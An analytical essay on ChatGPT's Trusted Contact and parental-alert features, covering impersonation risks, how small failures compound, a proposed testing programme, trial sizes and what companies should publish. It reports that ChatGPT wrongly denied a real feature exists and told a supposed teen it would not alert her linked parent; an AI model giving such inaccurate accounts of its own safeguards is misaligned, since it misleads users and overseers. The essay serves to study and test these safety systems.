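A chatbot company could adopt the same exception. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify a contact, so a reviewer could decide not to alert Craig without contradicting the company's description of Trusted Contact. China's companion rule makes the alert compulsory, which seems to give providers less freedom.

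But a brokerage firm has time to investigate, because stopping the payment keeps the money safe for up to 15 business days, and longer if the firm's review supports its suspicion. OpenAI can't pause a suicidal crisis while it investigates Craig. The firm also has account records and can telephone the customer, whereas the reviewer has only one side of the story. OpenAI would therefore have to act on weaker evidence and immediately bring in another source of help, rather than just delay the alert.

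FINRA's rule doesn't show how well such an exception works. Firms have to keep records of whom they notified and give those records to FINRA on request, but the rule doesn't require them to publish how often they bypassed a contact or how often they turned out to be wrong. OpenAI could publish both figures without identifying anyone.

In August 2026 FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a new rule, 2166, which would let firms delay suspicious transactions for any adult customer, for up to 10 business days. An earlier version required firms to notify the trusted contact even when the customer wasn't vulnerable. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, objected and wanted notification in those cases to be optional. The same objection could be made to China's compulsory alerts about financial losses.

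NASAA (2026), which represents state regulators, asked FINRA to consider making firms confirm each contact with the customer at least once a year. It also suggested verifying a contact's identity before telling them anything, and allowing a second contact in case the first is "unavailable or compromised". A second contact would help Helen only if Craig didn't choose that one too.

### What account recovery shows about impersonation

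Of the systems researchers have deliberately attacked, account recovery through friends is the most similar to Trusted Contact. In the system Schechter and colleagues built at Microsoft, a user named four people in advance. If she forgot her password, she phoned or visited them, and each could get a code for her. She needed three codes to get back in.

Of the 43 people the researchers invited, 24 dropped out or never started, many without giving a reason. Of the 19 who made the effort, 17 got all three codes. One of the other two had entered invalid email addresses for her friends, a mistake Trusted Contact would catch because the contact has to accept an invitation. The other had asked for the codes by text message, and two of her friends refused because the system had told them not to trust texts.

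Schechter and colleagues then tried to trick the friends, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Emails from a new address in the account holder's name mostly failed. Phone calls from a close friend or relative of the account holder were much more dangerous, and the researchers concluded that the system needed stronger protection against such calls.

Other backup methods have the same weakness. In two older studies that the researchers cite, people's partners guessed 33% and 39.5% of the answers to their personal security questions, while the account holders remembered only about 80%. A partner like Craig could therefore get into an account that a stranger couldn't, and then read the chats or name himself as the contact. OpenAI's instructions for adding a contact don't mention asking for the password again. Asking for it would stop someone who had picked up an unlocked phone, but not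 someone who knew the password.

Facebook's feature, also called Trusted Contacts, used a similar rule. According to *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications* (2014), users chose three to five friends and needed codes from three of them. A dishonest friend couldn't take over the account alone, but *Web password recovery* (2018) warns that such a friend might persuade the others to hand over their codes. It adds that having to name several friends may lead people to include someone they trust less. According to Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, its current version allows up to 10 contacts.

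Alerting more contacts makes it more likely that an unsafe person learns about the crisis, whereas requiring more contacts to cooperate makes an account harder to break into. Suppose each contact independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe. If OpenAI alerts three contacts, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 14%. If three have to cooperate to break into an account, the chance that all three are unsafe is about one in 8,000. This is another reason to alert a backup only when the first contact doesn't respond, and to let the user privately exclude any contact.

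### Pranks and forged messages

Human review is a poor defence against a prankster. Suppose a colleague finds Dana's laptop open and types a convincing suicide note into ChatGPT. The reviewer sees a serious message and can't tell who wrote it. The colleague, instead of Dana, sees the on-screen warning that OpenAI may notify Luis. Luis is badly frightened, and he may hesitate over the next alert, which could be real.

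OpenAI could also send the warning to Dana's phone or email and let her explain after entering her password, but the same message might expose Helen if Craig reads her email. Users should therefore be able to choose where warnings go. The default should be ChatGPT alone, because a prank does less damage than a warning that reaches an abuser. A prank is also less dangerous when the alert goes to a brother than when it goes to armed police, and Luis can usually clear it up by ringing Dana.

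A forger could copy the invitations that OpenAI sends by email, text message or WhatsApp without having access to Dana's account. A message saying that Dana has chosen Luis, and that he must sign in to accept, might trick him into revealing his password. Because real contacts don't need a ChatGPT account, OpenAI could state prominently that accepting never requires a password or a payment.

A forged alert would be harder to resist. If Luis reads that Dana may be suicidal and that he can click to see where she is, he will probably click. The genuine sample alert also contains links to advice, so he can't treat every link as a sign of fraud. OpenAI could remove the links from alerts. When contacts sign up, it could also tell them to respond to any alert by first ringing the user on a number they already have. Some friends in the Microsoft experiment refused to respond to a text, which suggests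 that people can follow a rule like this, although those friends weren't frightened for anyone's life.

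## Testing whether the path works

Even if nobody misuses Trusted Contact, a failure at any step between Dana's message to ChatGPT and Luis getting hold of her is enough to make the alert fail.

### How small failures add up

Suppose 20,000 people tell ChatGPT about a suicidal crisis, and 5% of them have an active contact. The table applies invented success rates to those 1,000 people.

| Step | Share that succeed | People still on track |
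|---|---|---|
| The software flags the conversation | 90% | 900 |
| A reviewer approves the alert | 90% | 810 |
| The message arrives | 95% | about 770 |
| The contact reads it within an hour | 60% | about 462 |
| The contact reaches the user | 70% | about 323 |

None of these rates looks terrible on its own, but their product is about 0.32 (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70). Contacts reach about 32% of the enrolled users in crisis, and about 1.6% of all 20,000.

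A perfect detector would raise the 32% only to 36%, whereas getting 80% of contacts to read the alert within an hour, instead of 60%, would raise it to 43%. A company that puts all its effort into detection may therefore be working on the wrong step. Enrolment limits the total even more. As long as only 5% of users have a contact, the system could help at most 5% of people in crisis, even if every other step worked perfectly.

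The 1.6% also assumes that people in crisis are as likely to have enrolled as everyone else. This is probably optimistic, since Bristol's students with probable depression were less likely to opt in. Each rate also has to be measured under realistic conditions. For example, a company might measure how quickly contacts read messages at noon but send most of its alerts at night. If perhaps 20% of contacts read messages within an hour at night, the 32% would fall to 11%.

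Anyone reporting a figure for the whole path should also report the share of alerts that were false, because a company could make the first two steps look perfect by alerting contacts about every low mood.

### What outsiders have found

NPR checked in September 2026 whether ChatGPT users learn that they can name a contact. The reporter, the editor and several other existing users had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact. A producer who was new to ChatGPT then installed the app, created an account and picked a voice without seeing any mention of the feature. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted.

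The lack of voice support may explain why ChatGPT denied having the feature, but a user who asks will probably believe the answer. This was an informal check by a handful of people, so it can't show how many users OpenAI does tell about the feature. OpenAI could answer that by publishing a number, but has reported only "good adoption".

Nobody appears to have published a test of the later steps of Trusted Contact. The closest evidence is about ChatGPT's alerts to parents, which also depend on software and human reviewers. When OpenAI launched these alerts in 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* said parents could expect them hours after a worrying conversation. A few weeks later, Common Sense Media (2025), a US group that rates technology for families, found that the alerts frequently took more than 24 hours.

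According to a letter quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* (2025), the most acute suicidal crises typically resolve within 24 to 48 hours. An alert that takes a day may therefore arrive after the worst has passed, or after an attempt.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a much larger test that Common Sense Media's research arm ran in 2026. Testers opened more than a dozen accounts with teenage ages and linked each one to a parent account. Posing as four invented teenagers, they wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

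In separate tests lasting several weeks, the institute did receive four alerts. Two came before OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of the testers raising the topic. Neither of these later alerts included the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't have known how recent the danger was.

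The press focused instead on the number of alerts per prompt, as in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). That comparison may make the alerts look worse than they are. The 450 prompts all came from one account, about 200 of them didn't call for a crisis resource, and a parent doesn't need a new alert for every message. The number of separate crises that led to at least one alert would be more useful.

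OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). A company representative told the press that linking accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity, and that OpenAI has committed to alerting parents within an hour once the accounts are linked. The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer, but it didn't publish how many were in each group. Common Sense Media replied that even the accounts linked for long enough had received no timely alert, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Reuters story.

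The institute thinks that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, because only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced any alerts. But those accounts had also been linked for weeks and were paid, while the new accounts were free. Any of these differences could explain the result. A better test would use accounts that have been linked for months and contain only homework conversations, and then have the teenager disclose a crisis. The result would matter for Trusted Contact too, because Dana may ask ChatGPT only for recipes all year before she has a crisis.

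Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, as ABC News noted, which gives it some reason to be lenient. As a campaigning group, it also has a reason to publicise failures. After seeing a draft of its test findings, OpenAI changed a help page to tell parents about the three-hour wait. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact doesn't mention a similar wait after the contact accepts, so testers should check whether there is one.

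The institute also found that ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old it wouldn't contact her parents, although her account was linked to a parent's. ChatGPT also wrongly told NPR's producer that a real feature didn't exist. Testers should ask ChatGPT about its alerts as well as try to trigger them.

Faster alerts are possible, at least for smaller services. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit messages of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

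### A programme of tests

An outside tester who receives no alert can't tell whether the software missed the crisis, a reviewer rejected the alert or the email went to spam. An independent team should therefore run the tests with the company's cooperation, so it can see where each failure happened. The team would need four kinds of test.

**Scripted conversations.** Clinicians write several hundred conversations and decide in advance which should trigger an alert. Some crises should be explicit and others only hinted at, since Common Sense Media found in November 2025 that leading chatbots missed warning signs in teenagers' messages. The harmless scripts should include song lyrics, fiction and other text that resembles a crisis. In some scripts, the user should take everything back. One of the institute's testers described signs of psychosis to ChatGPT, then claimed to be joking and asked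 it to forget what they had said. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory.

The company's reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may take more care over them. But reading test scripts takes time away from real crises, so the team should spread the scripts over several weeks and the company should add staff to cover them.

**Simulated users.** A script can't respond to what ChatGPT writes, so a second language model should play users whose troubles emerge over hundreds of messages. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations. The team can run the same simulated user on a new account, one full of homework chats and one with a history of distress, which would answer the question the institute left open. These tests should end when the software flags a chat, before it reaches the reviewers, because thousands of simulated crises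 would overwhelm them. Clinicians should read a sample of the chats, since a model may describe despair more neatly than a person in trouble would.

**Staged drills.** A user and their chosen contact agree that an alert will go out at an unannounced time in the next three months. The alert begins with the word "drill" and states that nobody is in danger, and the contact then tries to reach the user as if it were real. With 400 pairs, the team could estimate the share of contacts who succeed to within about five percentage points. Volunteers may respond faster than other contacts because they expect a drill, or more slowly because they know it isn't real. The team should start with people who haven't recently been suicidal, and run some drills at night and on weekends.

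**Attempts at abuse.** Security researchers and domestic violence advocates try to misuse the feature, for example by pressuring a volunteer to enrol or forging an invitation, to find weaknesses that OpenAI can fix. Because they will choose the attacks most likely to work, their success rate can't be used to estimate how often abuse happens.

| Test | What to measure | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
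| Scripted conversations | Crises and harmless conversations that lead to an approved alert within an hour | No misses in 300 explicit crises; at least 180 of 200 indirect ones caught; at most 4 alerts from 200 harmless conversations |
| Simulated users | Share of crises flagged, by length of conversation and type of account | At least 90% in every group, and no group more than five points below the best |
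| Staged drills | Share of contacts who reach the user within an hour of the message | At least 70% by day and 50% at night |
| Attempts at abuse | Planned attacks that succeed | None that sends news of a crisis to a contact the user has described as dangerous; a fix and a new test for any other success |

The pass marks are judgements, and a company could defend somewhat different ones if it chose them before seeing the results. The institute's own standard required ChatGPT to give a crisis resource in at least 95% of the cases that warranted one. ChatGPT did so in 88% of the suicide and self-harm cases, both before and after the August launch. The table's mark for explicit crises is stricter because someone who plainly states a plan is the easiest case to detect. The mark for drills is also demanding. In the invented example, only 42% of the messages that arrived led to contact with the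 user.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If the software and reviewers missed 1% of explicit crises, their chance of catching 300 in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5%. A run of 300 trials with no misses therefore puts the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. With no misses, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

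Even a 1% miss rate can leave many people without an alert. In the earlier example, where one ChatGPT user in a hundred enrolled, 18,000 enrolled users a week would write explicitly about suicide. A system with that miss rate would fail to send an alert for 180 of them.

The calculation only works if the trials are independent. If the team writes ten conversations and rewords each one 30 times, the software may succeed or fail on all 30 versions together. The evidence is then closer to ten trials, which can only show that the miss rate is below about 26%. The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it finds a miss, changes the software and repeats the test until it gets a clean run, that run will be partly luck. A single miss in the planned 300 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%.

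The result applies only to cases like those tested. A test of 300 explicit conversations in English doesn't show how the system handles hints or conversations in Arabic. The result also goes out of date when the company changes its software. Between the institute's two rounds of testing, the share of responses that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23% on the same prompts. The institute couldn't separate the effect of the new teen settings from that of other changes to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to repeat the tests after every major update.

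The same method can be applied to the institute's new accounts, which produced no alerts. If six of them had been linked for long enough, the true alert rate for such conversations would be below about 39%, with 95% confidence, which would be a serious failure. If only two had, the limit would be 78%, and the result would be weak evidence. Each of the four invented teenagers also appeared on several accounts, so even six accounts might not be six independent trials. The institute could resolve much of its dispute with OpenAI by publishing how long each account had been linked.

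### Why benefit is harder to show

A system can pass all of these tests and still prevent no suicide attempts. To measure its effect on attempts, researchers would have to compare people with and without the system, and they would need a huge number of people because attempts are rare.

Suppose 2% of a high-risk group would normally attempt suicide within a year, and the system reduces this to 1.5%. The number needed in each group is roughly:

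n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.015. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, so the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. The trial would need about 10,800 people per group. If only 62% completed the follow-up, as in the Michigan trial of peer support, researchers would need to recruit about 17,400 per group.

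A fall from 2% to 1.5% is also optimistic, because it would mean preventing a quarter of all attempts. If contacts reached users in only 32% of crises, as in the invented example, they would have to prevent more than three-quarters of the attempts in those crises. Detecting a smaller effect would require a larger trial.

Comparing people who have signed up with people who haven't would be easier but misleading, because everyone with an active contact has at least one person who agreed to help, and that alone may make them safer. Withholding alerts from people who had signed up would allow a fair comparison, but it would be a terrible thing to do to them.

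A company could instead randomise the offer. ChatGPT would invite half of a large group of adults to name a contact and leave the other half to find the feature in settings, as most users apparently have to now. Nobody would lose access to the feature. Researchers would then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they signed up.

This comparison is fair, but it dilutes the effect. If 20% of the people offered the feature enrolled, nobody in the other group did, and enrolment cut attempts by a quarter, the overall rate would fall only from 2% to 1.9%. Detecting that difference would take about 300,000 people per group. OpenAI has enough users to run such a trial, but it doesn't know who has attempted suicide. It would need participants' consent to follow them up through surveys or health records, and many would refuse or drop out.

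### Earlier signs of benefit and harm

Researchers could get a result much sooner by asking whether people in crisis talked to anyone. If the offer raised the share who contacted a trusted person within a day from 30% to 40%, a trial could detect the increase with about 350 people in crisis per group. Researchers would have to make the offer to far more people, because most won't have a crisis during the trial.

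Other useful outcomes are whether the user started or returned to treatment within a month and whether suicidal thoughts eased. These are worth knowing even though the trials of support teams and peer workers showed that more contact with helpers doesn't always mean fewer attempts.

The randomised offer can also be used to estimate the feature's effect on the people who enrol. Suppose 20% of those offered the feature sign up, compared with 2% of the others, and contact with trusted people during a crisis is 3.6 percentage points higher in the offered group. If the whole difference comes from the extra 18% who enrolled, contact rose by 20 percentage points among them. But the offer might also have prompted some people to ring a friend without enrolling, which would make this estimate too high.

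Some harms could look like success. If users have fewer flagged conversations after naming a contact, they may be less distressed, or they may have stopped telling ChatGPT the truth. Only an anonymous survey could distinguish these. Researchers should also track:

- how many users remove their contact, or stop using ChatGPT, soon after a warning
- how many alerts lead to a police visit or a hospital stay against the user's will
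- how many users felt forced to enrol, or were harmed by the contact's reaction
- how contacts themselves are coping a month after an alert

An independent board should see these figures during the trial and have the power to stop it.

Once the feature has enough users, OpenAI could also randomly vary details of the alert, such as whether it mentions that a trained person read the conversation. OpenAI would still send every alert, and would learn within weeks which version contacts read and act on sooner.

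### What companies should publish

Torney and Radesky published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* on the day OpenAI announced the product. They welcomed its commitments and asked for evidence that those commitments work. Two months later, the institute noted that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features. No company appears to have published data on how quickly or accurately it alerts parents or chosen contacts.

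OpenAI can time how long an alert takes to reach a parent, since it already times how long teenagers take to stop chatting after a break reminder. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers the company's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, released in October 2026. Fewer than 2% of teenagers chatted for more than three hours without a break. According to 凤凰网科技, nearly half of those who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. That coverage mentions no count of alerts to parents.

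For Trusted Contact, a report every six months could include:

- how many users OpenAI invited to name a contact, and how many have an active one
- how many invitations contacts accepted, declined or let expire
- how many conversations the software flagged among enrolled users, and what share the reviewers approved
- how long alerts took from the flagged message to delivery, and how many never arrived
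- how many alerts users or contacts later reported as mistaken
- how many alerts reviewers held back because the contact seemed dangerous
- the results of the scripted tests in each language, including the failures

OpenAI should publish the time within which 99% of alerts arrived, as well as the average, because an average can hide long delays. If 95 alerts arrive in half an hour and five take three days, the median is half an hour and the mean is about four hours. Neither figure shows that five people waited three days. OpenAI should also combine small groups in the published figures so that nobody can identify a user. It needn't publish the exact wording that triggers a flag, because that would help people who want to avoid being flagged.

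Missed crises are the hardest to count, because nobody gets an alert about them. Reading random chats to find them would be too slow. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week and the software misses one in ten of them, the chats of 10,000 users would contain only one or two missed crises. A more sensitive model could pick out likely cases for clinicians to read, as the researchers at Slingshot AI did with Ash. The clinicians would then be reading private conversations that the monitoring had not flagged, so when users name a contact, OpenAI should ask whether they agree to this.
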